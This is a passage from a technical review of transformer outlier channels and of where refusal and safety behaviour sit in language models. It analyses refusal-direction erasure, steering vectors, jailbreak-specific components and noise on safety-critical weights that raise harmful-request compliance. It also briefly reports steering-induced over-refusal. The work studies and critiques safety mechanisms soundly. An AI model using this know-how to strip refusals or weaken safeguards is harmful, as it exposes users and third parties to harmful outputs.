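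Two other studies find that outlier channels affect or predict a model's output. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) fine-tuned small models for particular tasks and found that a threshold on one outlier channel could often replace the whole output step with little loss of accuracy. These channels were already outliers before fine-tuning. This shows that the answer can be read from the channel, but the model may also represent it in many other places.

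Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* that outlier channels in the last layer favour common words. Each of the eight models they examined, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, had between 4 and 38 channels with extreme values on most inputs. In Pythia-12b, setting the 36 outlier channels to zero lowered next-word prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random channels made almost no difference. With only the outlier channels left, the model predicted "the" for about 30% of the texts. For the common words they favoured, these channels added about as much to the score as the other 5,084 combined.

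Five of the eight models behaved this way. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, zeroing the outliers hardly affected accuracy. Where the effect exists, it doesn't fully fit either account. The channels push towards particular words, so they do more than set scale, but a constant preference for "the" carries little information about the text. Most of these channels were not outliers in earlier layers, so this role cannot explain the outlier channels that persist through a network's middle layers.

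### Artifact or function?

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, describes a dispute between researchers who see large activations as an artifact of the architecture and those who think the model needs them. To test the first view, Vemula split the residual stream in two. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream, and a gate adds some of its contents to a protected stream, which the model uses for its prediction. If outliers arise only because one stream has to be both scratch space and the source of the prediction, the protected stream should not develop any.

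The protected stream did develop an outlier channel, although a smaller one than in a standard model. In models with 290 million parameters, the largest channel was 7.0 times the median in the protected stream and 28.3 times in a standard model. Vemula takes this as evidence that outliers have a function. However, the protected stream receives its contents from the scratch stream through a map that initially copies them exactly, and the outlier was in channel 22 of both streams, so copying alone could have produced it.

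The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider an outlier's position and size separately. Elhage and colleagues trained models in rotated coordinates without any loss of quality, so large values don't have to be on single channels. Their position is therefore an artifact of training, though their size can be useful. The harm from capping activations is consistent with this, since a large value can rescale the rest of the vector from any direction.

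A separate normalization scale γ for each channel can suppress an outlier only if the outlier is concentrated on a channel. If it is spread over many channels, the matrices that read the residual stream must filter out its direction instead, as they could in Elhage and colleagues' models, which had a single shared scale. Separate scales may therefore favor keeping an outlier used for rescaling on one channel. This could help explain why OrthoAdam and Muon removed outliers so much more completely when combined with a single scale.

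To test an outlier channel that overlaps with a refusal direction, replacing its value with its average over harmful and harmless prompts would be more informative than setting it to zero, because averaging removes the channel's variation but keeps its typical size. If the model still refused harmful requests, the channel would have been contributing only a constant size. If the model stopped refusing, the variation must matter, although it could still work by rescaling the other channels.

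## Can the training recipe predict which channel becomes an outlier?

The random seed, rather than the training recipe, determines which residual channels become outliers, because the recipe (the architecture, optimizer, data and settings) treats those channels alike. Attention keys are an exception, because rotary position encoding makes their channels differ before training starts. The recipe does predict fairly well that a model will develop outliers, roughly how large they will be, and which layers and tokens will carry them. Researchers can identify the outlier channels directly from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights. In the few models they have followed through training, those channels settled early and then stayed the same.

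### What a recipe does predict

The data, as well as the optimizer and the block design, may affect whether outliers appear. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found outlier channels in the language models BERT and RoBERTa and in an image model, but not in a protein sequence model or a speech model. They suggest that the protein and speech models lack outliers because their vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens, but did not test this.

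The size of massive activations follows a regular course. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked the ratio of the largest to the median activation in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. By the end of training, the ratio had reached 83 in the smallest model and 3,200 in the largest. One formula fitted the curves of all 188 layers closely:

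ratio at step t = A × e^(−rx) × log(x) + K, with x = st + c

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues then tried to predict the five constants from the architecture alone, using features such as layer depth and the number of attention heads relative to the model's width. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average.

| Constant | Role in the curve | R² on test layers |
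|---|---|---|
| K | Long-run level | 0.85 |
| r | Rate of decay | 0.66 |
| A | Amplitude | 0.48 |
| c | Time offset | 0.45 |
| s | Time scale, which sets when the ratio peaks | 0.06 |

The architecture predicted the long-run level well but the timing of the peak hardly at all. Even the good scores somewhat overstate the accuracy, because they come from the best of five prediction methods for each constant, and the test layers belong to the same nine models as the training layers. Those models vary little in design apart from size.

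Optimizer settings also affect the outlier's size, but not always in a simple way. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, raising the learning rate from 0.000075 to 0.0003 increased the largest activation from 1,447 to 3,818, but a rate of 0.0012 gave only 2,723. Training on twice as much text roughly halved the 3,818 figure, to 1,848. With one run per setting, these results support little more than an order-of-magnitude prediction.

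A recipe also narrows down the layers and tokens where the massive activation is likely to appear. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues examined, it arises in the first fifth of the network, for example in block 10 of 96 in Qwen2.5 14B and in block 14 of 80 in Qwen3 14B. It nearly always appears at the first token, which agrees with Ran-Milo's proof that some tasks require a sink there. The proof doesn't determine the channel, because the start token's marker could lie along any direction. The exact layer and the position of the sink also depend partly on chance, since McClendon and colleagues found that both varied between runs that differed only in their seed.

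### Why the channel number is left to chance

Suppose a model has 1,024 residual channels and ends its training with the largest outlier on channel 357. Now go back to the initial weights and swap everything attached to channel 357 with everything attached to channel 7. This includes the entries in the embedding table, the normalization scales, and the rows or columns of every matrix that writes to the stream or reads from it. Then train the swapped model on the same data in the same order:

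1. The swapped model starts out computing the same function as the original, because every layer finds the same numbers under new labels.
2. It therefore has the same loss, and its gradient is the original gradient with the corresponding entries swapped.
3. Adam applies one formula to every parameter separately, so its step is also the original step with those entries swapped.
4. The two runs remain swapped copies at every later step, and the second one ends with its largest outlier on channel 7.

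The initial weights are random, and the set with channels 7 and 357 swapped was exactly as likely to come up as the original. An outlier is therefore as likely on channel 7 as on channel 357. The same is true of any two channels, so before initialization, each channel has a 1 in 1,024 chance of carrying the largest outlier.

This is a derivation, not an experimental result. Its third step relies on Adam's symmetry under reordering of the axes. Singh states this symmetry for the inner dimension shared by two multiplied matrices. The residual stream is a larger case of the same kind, with many matrices sharing one set of channels.

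The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- The initial weights follow the same distribution for every residual channel.
- No part of the architecture depends on a residual channel's number. The original transformer of 2017 breaks this rule, because it marks positions by adding sine waves of different frequencies to different channels.
- The optimizer uses the same settings, including weight decay, for every channel.
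- The order of the data and any random choices during training, such as dropout, do not depend on channel numbers.

Every channel can still have the same chance of becoming an outlier when the training recipe slightly breaks the symmetry between channels. For example, some low-precision number formats give each block of neighbouring channels a common scale, so arbitrary reordering is no longer a symmetry. But if all blocks have the same size, swapping whole blocks and reordering channels within a block are still symmetries, and these are enough to make the chances equal.

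The derivation applies equally to SGD and Muon, because it requires symmetry only under reordering channels, not under rotation. It isn't specific to outliers, so it also covers the refusal direction if post-training meets the same assumptions. In that case, each channel's squared weight in the refusal direction must average exactly 1/d over all possible seeds, though any single run could still spread refusal very unevenly across channels.

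### What the random seed changes

If the recipe favoured particular channels, the same channel numbers should recur from run to run. McClendon and colleagues found no overlap between the three largest sink channels in each of their three Pythia-410m runs. The derivation predicts this, since two runs with 1,024 channels each should share a top-three channel by chance less than 1% of the time.

Their own model, with 51 million parameters and 512 channels, fits less well. The top three channels were 207, 399 and 308 with one seed and 263, 114 and 399 with another. The chance of a shared channel here is just under 2%, and the chance of at least one match across all four comparisons is about 4%. Channel 399 may have recurred by coincidence, or the training setup may slightly violate one of the assumptions, but five runs are too few to tell.

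Older models show the same variation. The published BERT-base has its outliers in channels 308 and 381, but Puccetti and colleagues found them in channels 218 and 674 of a version that other researchers retrained from a different seed. The number of outliers can also change. Kovaleva and colleagues, in *BERT Busters* (2021), trained their own copy of a smaller BERT and found one outlier channel, while the published model had two. McClendon and colleagues found between one and three sink channels, depending on the seed.

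A seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the training data, and these comparisons do not separate their effects. Data order could affect which of the many small initial differences between channels grows, but it cannot make a channel more likely to become an outlier because of its number.

Such a difference could plausibly grow through feedback. Suppose a word that makes up 4% of the text happens to start with a value of 3 in one channel. That word alone shifts the channel's average by 0.12, while the random values of rarer words largely cancel out. A weight that reads from this channel receives gradients with the same sign from many tokens, and Adam turns consistent gradients into full-sized steps. As later layers come to rely on the channel, training pushes earlier layers more strongly to write to it.

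The channel with the largest value early in training does not always stay the largest. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest value moved from channel 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000 of 40,000. In Pythia-410m, the top three channels settled after only about 3% of the run, but the fourth-largest later collapsed. The channel ranking at step 8,000 had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the final ranking. A developer could therefore identify the largest channels early, but not the full ranking.

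Some retraining studies find the residual stream stable across seeds, which may seem to contradict the discussion above. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small GPT-style designs, most of them 50 times. Head numbers are as arbitrary as channel numbers, so they matched each attention head to the most similar head in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads.

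Bali and colleagues compared residual streams with centred kernel alignment, which uses only the dot products between tokens. These stay the same when the channels are reordered or rotated, so two models that differed only in having their outlier on channel 357 or channel 7 would get a perfect score. The study is evidence that retraining reproduces the relations between tokens, but it doesn't test whether the same channel numbers recur.

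### Why key channels are different

The relabelling argument fails for the keys and queries of models with rotary position encoding, which rotates each pair of channels by a different angle per token. Swapping two pairs changes the function the model computes, so the pairs are not interchangeable even before training.

Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, used this to predict where large keys occur. For an average query and an average key at a distance of p tokens, one pair adds the following to the attention score:

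contribution = length of query part × length of key part × cos(φ + θp)

where φ is the angle between the two at distance zero. A head can use such a pair to lower the scores of all distant tokens relative to the current one. This works only if the contribution never returns to its starting value within the model's context length, the longest text it can process. The pair must therefore turn through less than a full circle over that length:

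θ × context length < 2π

Llama 2 7B has 64 pairs per head and a context of 4,096 tokens, so θ must be below 0.00153. Only the 18 slowest pairs qualify. Jonasson counted a pair in a given head and layer as an outlier if its average key had a length above 6, then checked how many outliers were below this bound on θ.

| Model | Pairs that satisfy the bound | Outlier pairs | Outliers that satisfy the bound |
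|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 634 | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 1,242 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 640 | 92% |

The last column rises to 99% or 100% with stricter outlier thresholds. The DeepSeek count includes each key 16 times because 16 heads share it, so it represents only 40 distinct outliers.

The bound depends only on the frequencies and the context length, which developers choose in advance. It excludes about 70% of the pairs almost without error, but it does not identify which of the remaining pairs are outliers. In Llama 2 7B, about 18,400 pairs across all heads and layers satisfy the bound, and only about 6% of them are outliers. In Phi-1, the largest values cluster at pair 12 in many heads and layers, but Jonasson did not test whether a new seed would produce the same pair. Jonasson also did not train models with altered frequencies to see whether the outliers move as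 the bound predicts.

Other work supports this. Jonasson reports that Jin and colleagues independently found massive values in the rotary pairs of queries and keys in 2025, and that Liu and colleagues found that value vectors, which rotary position encoding does not rotate, lack the large channels that keys have. This difference matters for compressing the KV cache.

The exception applies only to attention, since key channels are numbered separately within each head. Knowing that pair 12 will be large doesn't help predict which residual channels will be large. Large key channels and large residual channels can still be connected, because large keys help create sinks. In one Phi-1 head, only two of more than 800 keys had a positive dot product with the average query in pair 12. They belonged to an end-of-text marker and the first line break, and both tokens became sinks.

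### What a checkpoint adds

Running a finished model on a few texts is enough to find its outlier channels. In Pythia-410m, the top three sink channels were the same for ten unrelated passages. Their combined share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training.

A base model's outlier channels will probably remain outliers after instruction tuning. Its channels are no longer alike, so the relabelling argument does not make them equally likely to be outliers in the tuned model. Moving an outlier from channel 357 to channel 7 would require shrinking the weights that write to channel 357, growing those that write to channel 7, and adjusting every layer that reads from either. Tuning is unlikely to make all these changes, because they would only relabel the channels and leave the loss the same.

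McClendon and colleagues have direct evidence that an established outlier channel tends to persist. In their small model, they set all the weights that write to the largest channel to zero and resumed training for a few hundred steps, and the activation grew back in the same channel. They also warn that a sink could re-form on other channels if someone suppresses the current ones. An outlier might well move if its channel stayed blocked permanently, but the differences between seeds that they cite as confirmation cannot confirm this, because they come from separate runs.

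Evidence from fine-tuning is older and less direct. Puccetti and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then disabled two outlier channels, 308 and 381. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random channels had no effect, so the tuned model still depended on its inherited outliers. They also report an earlier finding by Kovaleva and colleagues that a model recovers fully if the outliers are removed before fine-tuning. Evidently the task doesn't need these channels, and fine-tuning keeps them because the model already has them.

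BERT is a small model, and learning a single classification task is a much narrower change than learning to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For a chat model with a public base version, the direct test is to run both models on the same texts and compare their largest channels. If the same channels are largest in both, pre-training determined the outlier channels, and any overlap with refusal must have developed around channels that were already large.

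## Is the refusal direction concentrated in a few channels?

In the four models where researchers have measured it, the refusal direction is spread over the channels of the residual stream almost as evenly as a random direction. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, found that 51 to 54% of the channels account for 95% of the direction's squared length. For a random direction, the figure is about 55%. They nevertheless conclude that refusal favours particular channels, mainly because of a control experiment that cannot support this conclusion. A few channels do have unusually large weights, but the published figures don't show how much refusal depends on them or whether they are also outlier channels.

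### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues tested their single refusal direction in five families of chat models: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Some of these models had learned to refuse through fine-tuning on example answers, and others through preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The direction controlled refusal in both groups. Adding it to Gemma 7B's activations made the model refuse to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

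A single direction did not account for all refusals. In a test with 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B with the direction erased complied with 79.9% of the requests when it ran without its standard system prompt (the developer's general instructions), but with only 22.6% when the prompt was present. The Qwen models complied about equally often with or without the prompt.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for further directions by studying what safety training changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. For each layer, they fitted the linear map that best predicts the trained model's activations from the original model's. They then split the change into perpendicular components, ordered by size.

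The largest component predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to the ways jailbreaks disguise requests, such as mentions of ChatGPT or words that set up a fictional scene. Erasing one small component in layer 14 stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks but not the others. This method captures only what one round of training changed. Many components match jailbreak patterns, which is unsurprising because the model could already refuse plain harmful requests and the harmful training examples were jailbreaks.

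*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

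Joad and colleagues call the directions geometrically distinct, but they also have a lot in common. Two random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If each of the 11 directions consists of a common part and a remainder unrelated to the other ten, the cosine between any two equals the common part's share of the squared length, which is about one half. Averaging all 11 directions keeps the common part while the remainders largely cancel, so the common share rises to about 92%.

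This simple model fits the experimental results. Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Erasing a direction had more specific effects. Erasing one computed from a single category stopped at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama 3 8B, though in Qwen 7B erasing one such direction stopped 74%. Erasing a direction computed from a mix of all 11 categories stopped 70 to 87%.

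The number of directions that matter also depends on the purpose. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary along more directions than refusals of harmful ones. But vectors that steer a model towards some other behaviour can weaken refusal as a side effect, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that removing a single refusal direction from them worked best. This reduced harmful answers by 6.8%, while removing more directions preserved less of the intended behaviour.

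None of this determines how many channels refusal uses, because each of several directions could spread over every channel. If refusal uses k directions at right angles, a channel's share is the sum of its squared weights in those directions, which averages k/d over all d channels. Siu and colleagues studied the simpler question of how a single direction spreads over the channels.

### Components and channels in four models

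Siu and colleagues computed a refusal direction at the layer where erasing it had the greatest effect. The residual stream at that point comes from the embedding table and the earlier attention and feed-forward blocks, which they call upstream components. They looked for a small set of these components where erasing the direction from their outputs alone would reproduce the effect. Then they repeated the test using only the direction's largest-weight channels, just enough to make up 95% of its squared length.

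The table gives the effect on 512 new harmful prompts, as a percentage of the effect of erasing the direction from the residual stream itself.

| Model | Components in the set | Effect with these components | Channels used | Effect with these components and channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 (48%) | 88.3% | 51.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 90.9% | 53.1% | 87.8% |
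| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 (38%) | 96.5% | 54.3% | 93.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 (29%) | 100.5% | 54.3% | 98.6% |

The evidence on components is fairly good. Using only the components outside the set produced an effect of 1.6% in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi, but 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen. When Siu and colleagues repeated the search and broke ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in every run. The sets reproduce most of the effect but account for only 50 to 63% of the direction itself. These results are about components, so we can't use them to tell whether the direction is concentrated in a few channels.

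Siu and colleagues interpret the channel counts as evidence of a privileged basis, writing that refusal "occupies a small number of near-axis-aligned dimensions". In Gemma, however, the count is 51% of the channels, or about 1,175 of 2,304.

### How many channels a random direction needs

The largest half of a vector's entries always accounts for at least half of its squared length, and usually for much more. The count of 51 to 54% is therefore meaningful only when compared with the count for a direction that is not weighted toward any channel.

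The entries of a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions closely follow a bell curve. Rescale them to a standard deviation of 1 and keep only those larger than t in absolute value. If φ is the density of the bell curve and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point, then

share of channels kept = 2 × (1 − Φ(t))

share of squared length kept = 2 × ∫ z² φ(z) dz, from t to infinity

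The derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so integrating by parts gives

share of squared length kept = share of channels kept + 2tφ(t)

This equals 0.95 when t is 0.593, where the share of channels is 0.553 and the second term is 0.397. The table compares this baseline with the four models. The models' 90% figures follow from the sizes of the leftover sets in another experiment by Siu and colleagues.

| Share of squared length | Random direction | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Mistral Small 3.2 |
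|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44.5% of channels | 40.1% | 41.8% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| 95% | 55.3% of channels | 51.0% | 53.1% | 54.3% | 54.3% |

All four refusal directions are slightly more concentrated than a random one. In Gemma the difference is too large to be chance, because the 95% count for random directions with 2,304 entries has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 percentage points. The one-point differences in Phi and Mistral are much closer to what chance could produce.

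Siu and colleagues also report that around 10% of the channels preserved up to half of the effect. This is unremarkable too, because the largest 10% of a random direction's entries account for 44% of its squared length, and the largest 12% account for half.

The paper is inconsistent about Qwen's threshold. A list of settings gives it as 97.5%, but two other tables pair Qwen's count with a 95% threshold. If the threshold was 97.5%, Qwen's 53% would be a sign of real concentration, because a random direction would need 64% of its channels to reach that threshold.

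### A few unusually large weights

Siu and colleagues describe the weights of the refusal direction as "roughly Gaussian" but with heavy tails. They counted a weight as an outlier if it fell outside the middle half of the weights by more than 2.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). Phi had one outlier and Qwen had eight. A direction with a few thousand Gaussian weights would usually have none, because only about one in 19,000 would lie that far out.

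The heavy tail is therefore real, but it consists of a handful of channels. It doesn't explain why half of the channels hold 95% of the squared length, because that happens even without a heavy tail. Siu and colleagues argue that a few channels hold a disproportionate share of the squared length, but they report only the number of outliers, not their share.

The 95% count can also miss strong concentration. If one of 2,304 channels held a quarter of the squared length and the other weights followed a bell curve, the count would fall only from 55.3% to 51.0%. The kurtosis of the weights would rise from 3, its value for a bell curve, to about 146.

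Gemma's direction has a single large outlier, and its counts would roughly fit this example. They would also fit a direction with moderately larger weights on many channels. The squared weight of the largest channel would distinguish the two cases much better than the number of channels needed to reach 95%.

### What the rotation control tested

To show that the channels themselves matter, Siu and colleagues rotated the refusal direction at random but left the model's activations unrotated. They then repeated the test with the same number of channels, choosing those with the largest weights in the rotated direction. The effect fell from 97–102% of the full effect to 0.6–11.2%. They attribute the drop to the loss of alignment with the channels.

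But a rotated direction no longer represents refusal. For example, suppose a model has two channels and the refusal direction is (0.8, 0.6). Rotating it by 90 degrees gives (−0.6, 0.8). Erasing this new direction doesn't change any activation's component along (0.8, 0.6), so the model refuses as before, however many channels the test uses.

A random rotation in thousands of dimensions has nearly the same result. In Gemma, the rotated direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with the original, so it would contain only about 0.04% of the original's squared length. Erasing it should barely affect refusal, with or without a restriction to certain channels. Erasing the rotated direction using all channels would test this, but the appendix on this control reports only the restricted version. If the unrestricted version also failed to remove refusal, as it almost certainly would, the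 control would provide no evidence about whether the refusal direction is concentrated in a few channels. The results also barely differed between the five random rotations, which is consistent with all of them missing the refusal direction.

A second control used the channels with the smallest weights. These made up 46 to 60% of all channels but held only 5 to 10% of the direction's squared length, and they had an effect of at most 15%. On average, erasing a direction through some of its channels reduces the gap between harmful and harmless activations along that direction by the share of squared length those channels hold. Siu and colleagues conclude that the large weights have a special function, since a similar number of channels with small weights did not work. But closing only 5 to 10% of the gap should have little effect in any coordinate system.

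A sound control would rotate the direction and the activations together, so that the direction still represents refusal and only the coordinates differ. If refusal is concentrated in a few of the model's own channels, the top channels should reproduce more of the effect than the same number of top rotated coordinates. The comparison should use a small number, such as the top 1%, which hold only about 8% of the squared length of a random direction. Capturing 95% of the squared length would take about 55% of the rotated coordinates, which leaves little room for a difference.

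A simpler test compares only the direction's weights on each channel, without intervening on the model. A researcher could rotate the direction at random thousands of times and count how often its largest weight is at least as large as in the original coordinates. Repeating this for directions that represent other subjects would show whether any concentration is specific to refusal.

### Keeping only some channels

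Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested random sets of channels for comparison, which Siu and colleagues did not. They set some entries of refusal vectors to zero, then added the vectors to the activations of three models. In one version they zeroed entries at random, and in another they zeroed the smallest entries. In a third they used gradients to keep the channels where a change most strongly affects the model's choice between refusing and answering.

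The table shows how many of 200 harmless prompts the models refused. With the complete vector, they refused 97 to 100%.

| Model | Entries set to zero | Random choice | Smallest weights removed | Most sensitive channels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 97% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95% | 12.5% | 52% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
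| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 22% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 3.5% | 34% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56% | 88% | 98.5% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88% | 5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 2% | 57% | 80.5% |

A random half of the channels was nearly enough to induce refusal in all three models. When Cheng and colleagues instead used the vector to suppress refusal of harmful requests, a random half preserved most of the effect in Llama and Qwen, but in Gemma the success rate fell from 80% to 52%. They conclude that many channels carry the refusal signal redundantly. However, the complete vector may be stronger than it needs to be, in which case using all channels at half strength might have worked as well.

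Keeping the largest weights worked much better than keeping random ones, but this could happen without a privileged basis too. The largest 16% of a random direction's entries hold 58% of its squared length, while a random 16% hold only about 16%.

The last column is better evidence of concentration. With only 3 to 5% of the channels, the models refused 80 to 97% of the harmless prompts, far more than with the same number of channels chosen by weight. A channel's importance therefore depends on both its weight in the refusal direction and how later layers respond to it. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat this selection in rotated coordinates, so it is unclear whether the model's own channels are special or whether any basis would have a small set of sensitive coordinates.

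General disruption of the model is also a simpler explanation for their most extreme result than a refusal signal stored in a few channels. In Llama, nine of 3,072 channels suppressed refusal on one benchmark almost as well as the complete vector, with a success rate of 83% compared with 87%. But the same nine channels made the model refuse only 4.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 97% for the complete vector. They also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 12.0 without any vector to 20.9, while the complete vector raised it only to 15.8.

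Changing these channels evidently affects much more than refusal. Changing an outlier channel could have such a broad effect, because it rescales all the other channels at the next normalization. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether any of the nine channels was an outlier.

They also compared refusal vectors produced by three different methods. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but their sensitive channels overlapped more than chance would predict. Some overlap is expected, because the gradients used to select the channels depend on how the model responds at that layer as well as on the vector.

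### Refusal weights and outlier channels

If a privileged basis shaped the refusal direction, the components that build it might all write to the same channels. Siu and colleagues compared each component's largest average outputs on harmful prompts with the largest weights of the refusal direction. In all four models, different components had their largest outputs on different channels. Siu and colleagues suggest that the concentration appears only when the components' outputs are added together.

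However, adding many unrelated contributions usually makes a vector less concentrated in a few channels. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of its entries becomes closer to a bell curve, which is roughly how the refusal weights are distributed. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, outlier channels depended on many layers sharing the same coordinates.

This comparison is limited because a component's average output on harmful prompts also includes parts unrelated to harm. Subtracting its average output on harmless prompts would isolate the part that contributes to the refusal direction.

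Siu and colleagues use "outlier" to mean a large weight in the refusal direction, not a channel with large activations, and they did not compare the two. The large weights could easily fall on channels with large activations, since even a small relative change in such a channel can give it a large weight in the refusal direction. Work on the KV cache comes closer to making this comparison, but it concerns the channels of keys and values, not those of the residual stream.

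Roh and colleagues listed several large channels in Gemma 2 2B, including channel 535. Siu and colleagues found one outlying weight in the model's refusal direction. Looking up that weight's channel number would show whether it falls in one of these channels, although a match in one model could be a coincidence of that training run.

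## Which layers, heads and weights carry safety behaviour?

Adding noise to a well-chosen 1% of a model's weights can make it comply with several times as many harmful requests. But the choice of weights depends on the prompts used, so this sensitivity does not prove that safety has a fixed location. The most important layers also vary from model to model. One study links this variation to architecture, but its models also differ in developer, size and generation.

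### How a weight gets a safety score

A safety score estimates how much a model's behaviour on harmful prompts would change if one weight changed. SNIP, which researchers first used to decide which weights to remove from a network, computes

SNIP score = |weight × gradient|

where the gradient is that of the loss on a safe answer. Removing a weight changes it by its own size, so the product approximates the effect of removal.

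Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, argue that a weight's own size is a poor guide to how far it is likely to move. Their score, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), uses a typical change instead. They compute it in five steps:

1. Give the model harmful prompts and let it answer.
2. Have a judge model, Llama Guard 3, estimate the probability that each answer is safe. The average is the model's safety value.
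3. Compute the gradient of the safety value for every weight. Tokens are discrete and have no gradient, so a smooth mixture concentrated on one token stands in for each of them.
4. Estimate the typical change in the weight by a standard deviation, σ. A single weight in one checkpoint has no spread of its own, so σ presumably describes the matrix it belongs to.
5. Multiply σ by the gradient, drop the sign, and select the highest-scoring weights, for example the top 1%.

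Suppose a weight of 0.001 has a gradient of 0.5 and belongs to a matrix with a σ of 0.02. Its ESI score is 0.01, so a typical change to the weight would shift the average probability of a safe answer by about one percentage point. The SNIP formula gives only 0.0005 because the weight is small.

To test the scores, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the selected weights and measured how many harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded. A request counted as successful only if GPT-4o judged that the model had fully complied, so nonsense output would not have counted. The table gives success rates in percent for instruction-tuned models.

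| Model | No noise | Noise on random 1% | Noise on SNIP's top 1% | Noise on ESI's top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3 | 15.6 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.0 | 13.4 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.5 | 20.1 | 31.8 | 45.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 9.1 | 9.4 | 15.4 | 33.1 |

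The random control makes this good evidence that some weights matter far more than others. In Llama 3 8B, adding noise to 0.1% of the weights raised the success rate to 42.4%, and extending the noise from 1% to 5% of the weights added only three percentage points.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The last three models in the table are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has several parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token. The other four models are dense, so every token passes through all the weights.

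Qi and colleagues added up the ESI scores in each layer. In dense models, the highest totals were in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices of attention. In mixture-of-experts models, they were in the feed-forward experts of the late layers.

Part of this difference could arise because a sum grows with the number of weights in it, and a mixture-of-experts design multiplies the feed-forward weights but not the attention weights. This could explain a shift from attention to feed-forward blocks, but not a shift from middle to late layers, because every layer in a model like Mixtral has the same number of experts.

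The comparison also has no matched pair of models. The dense models are Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and the mixture-of-experts models are Mixtral and Qwen3, so the two groups also differ in training data and post-training. Even the Qwen models come from different generations. The noise experiment suggests that such differences matter. ESI-guided noise raised success rates by 21 to 26 points in all four Qwen models and by 40 to 47 points in the Llama and Mixtral models, and both ranges include dense and mixture-of-experts models. A fairer test would compare Mixtral with Mistral 7B, whose architecture it builds on, or compare dense and mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3.

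Dense models differ greatly in which layers matter most for safety. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study, *Panacea*, found the most safety-critical layers early in Llama 2 7B, in the middle and at the end of Gemma 2 9B, and at the very end of Qwen2 7B. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), the most sensitive layer ranges from layer 0 to layer 31 across dense models, while Mixtral has no dominant layer. Late safety-critical layers are therefore not unique to mixture-of-experts models.

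In mixture-of-experts models, refusal can also depend on particular experts. *SAFEx* (2025) reports that disabling a small subset of experts significantly weakened refusal in several of these models. Dense models have no experts to disable, so this result can't be used to compare the two designs directly.

### Do different prompts select the same weights?

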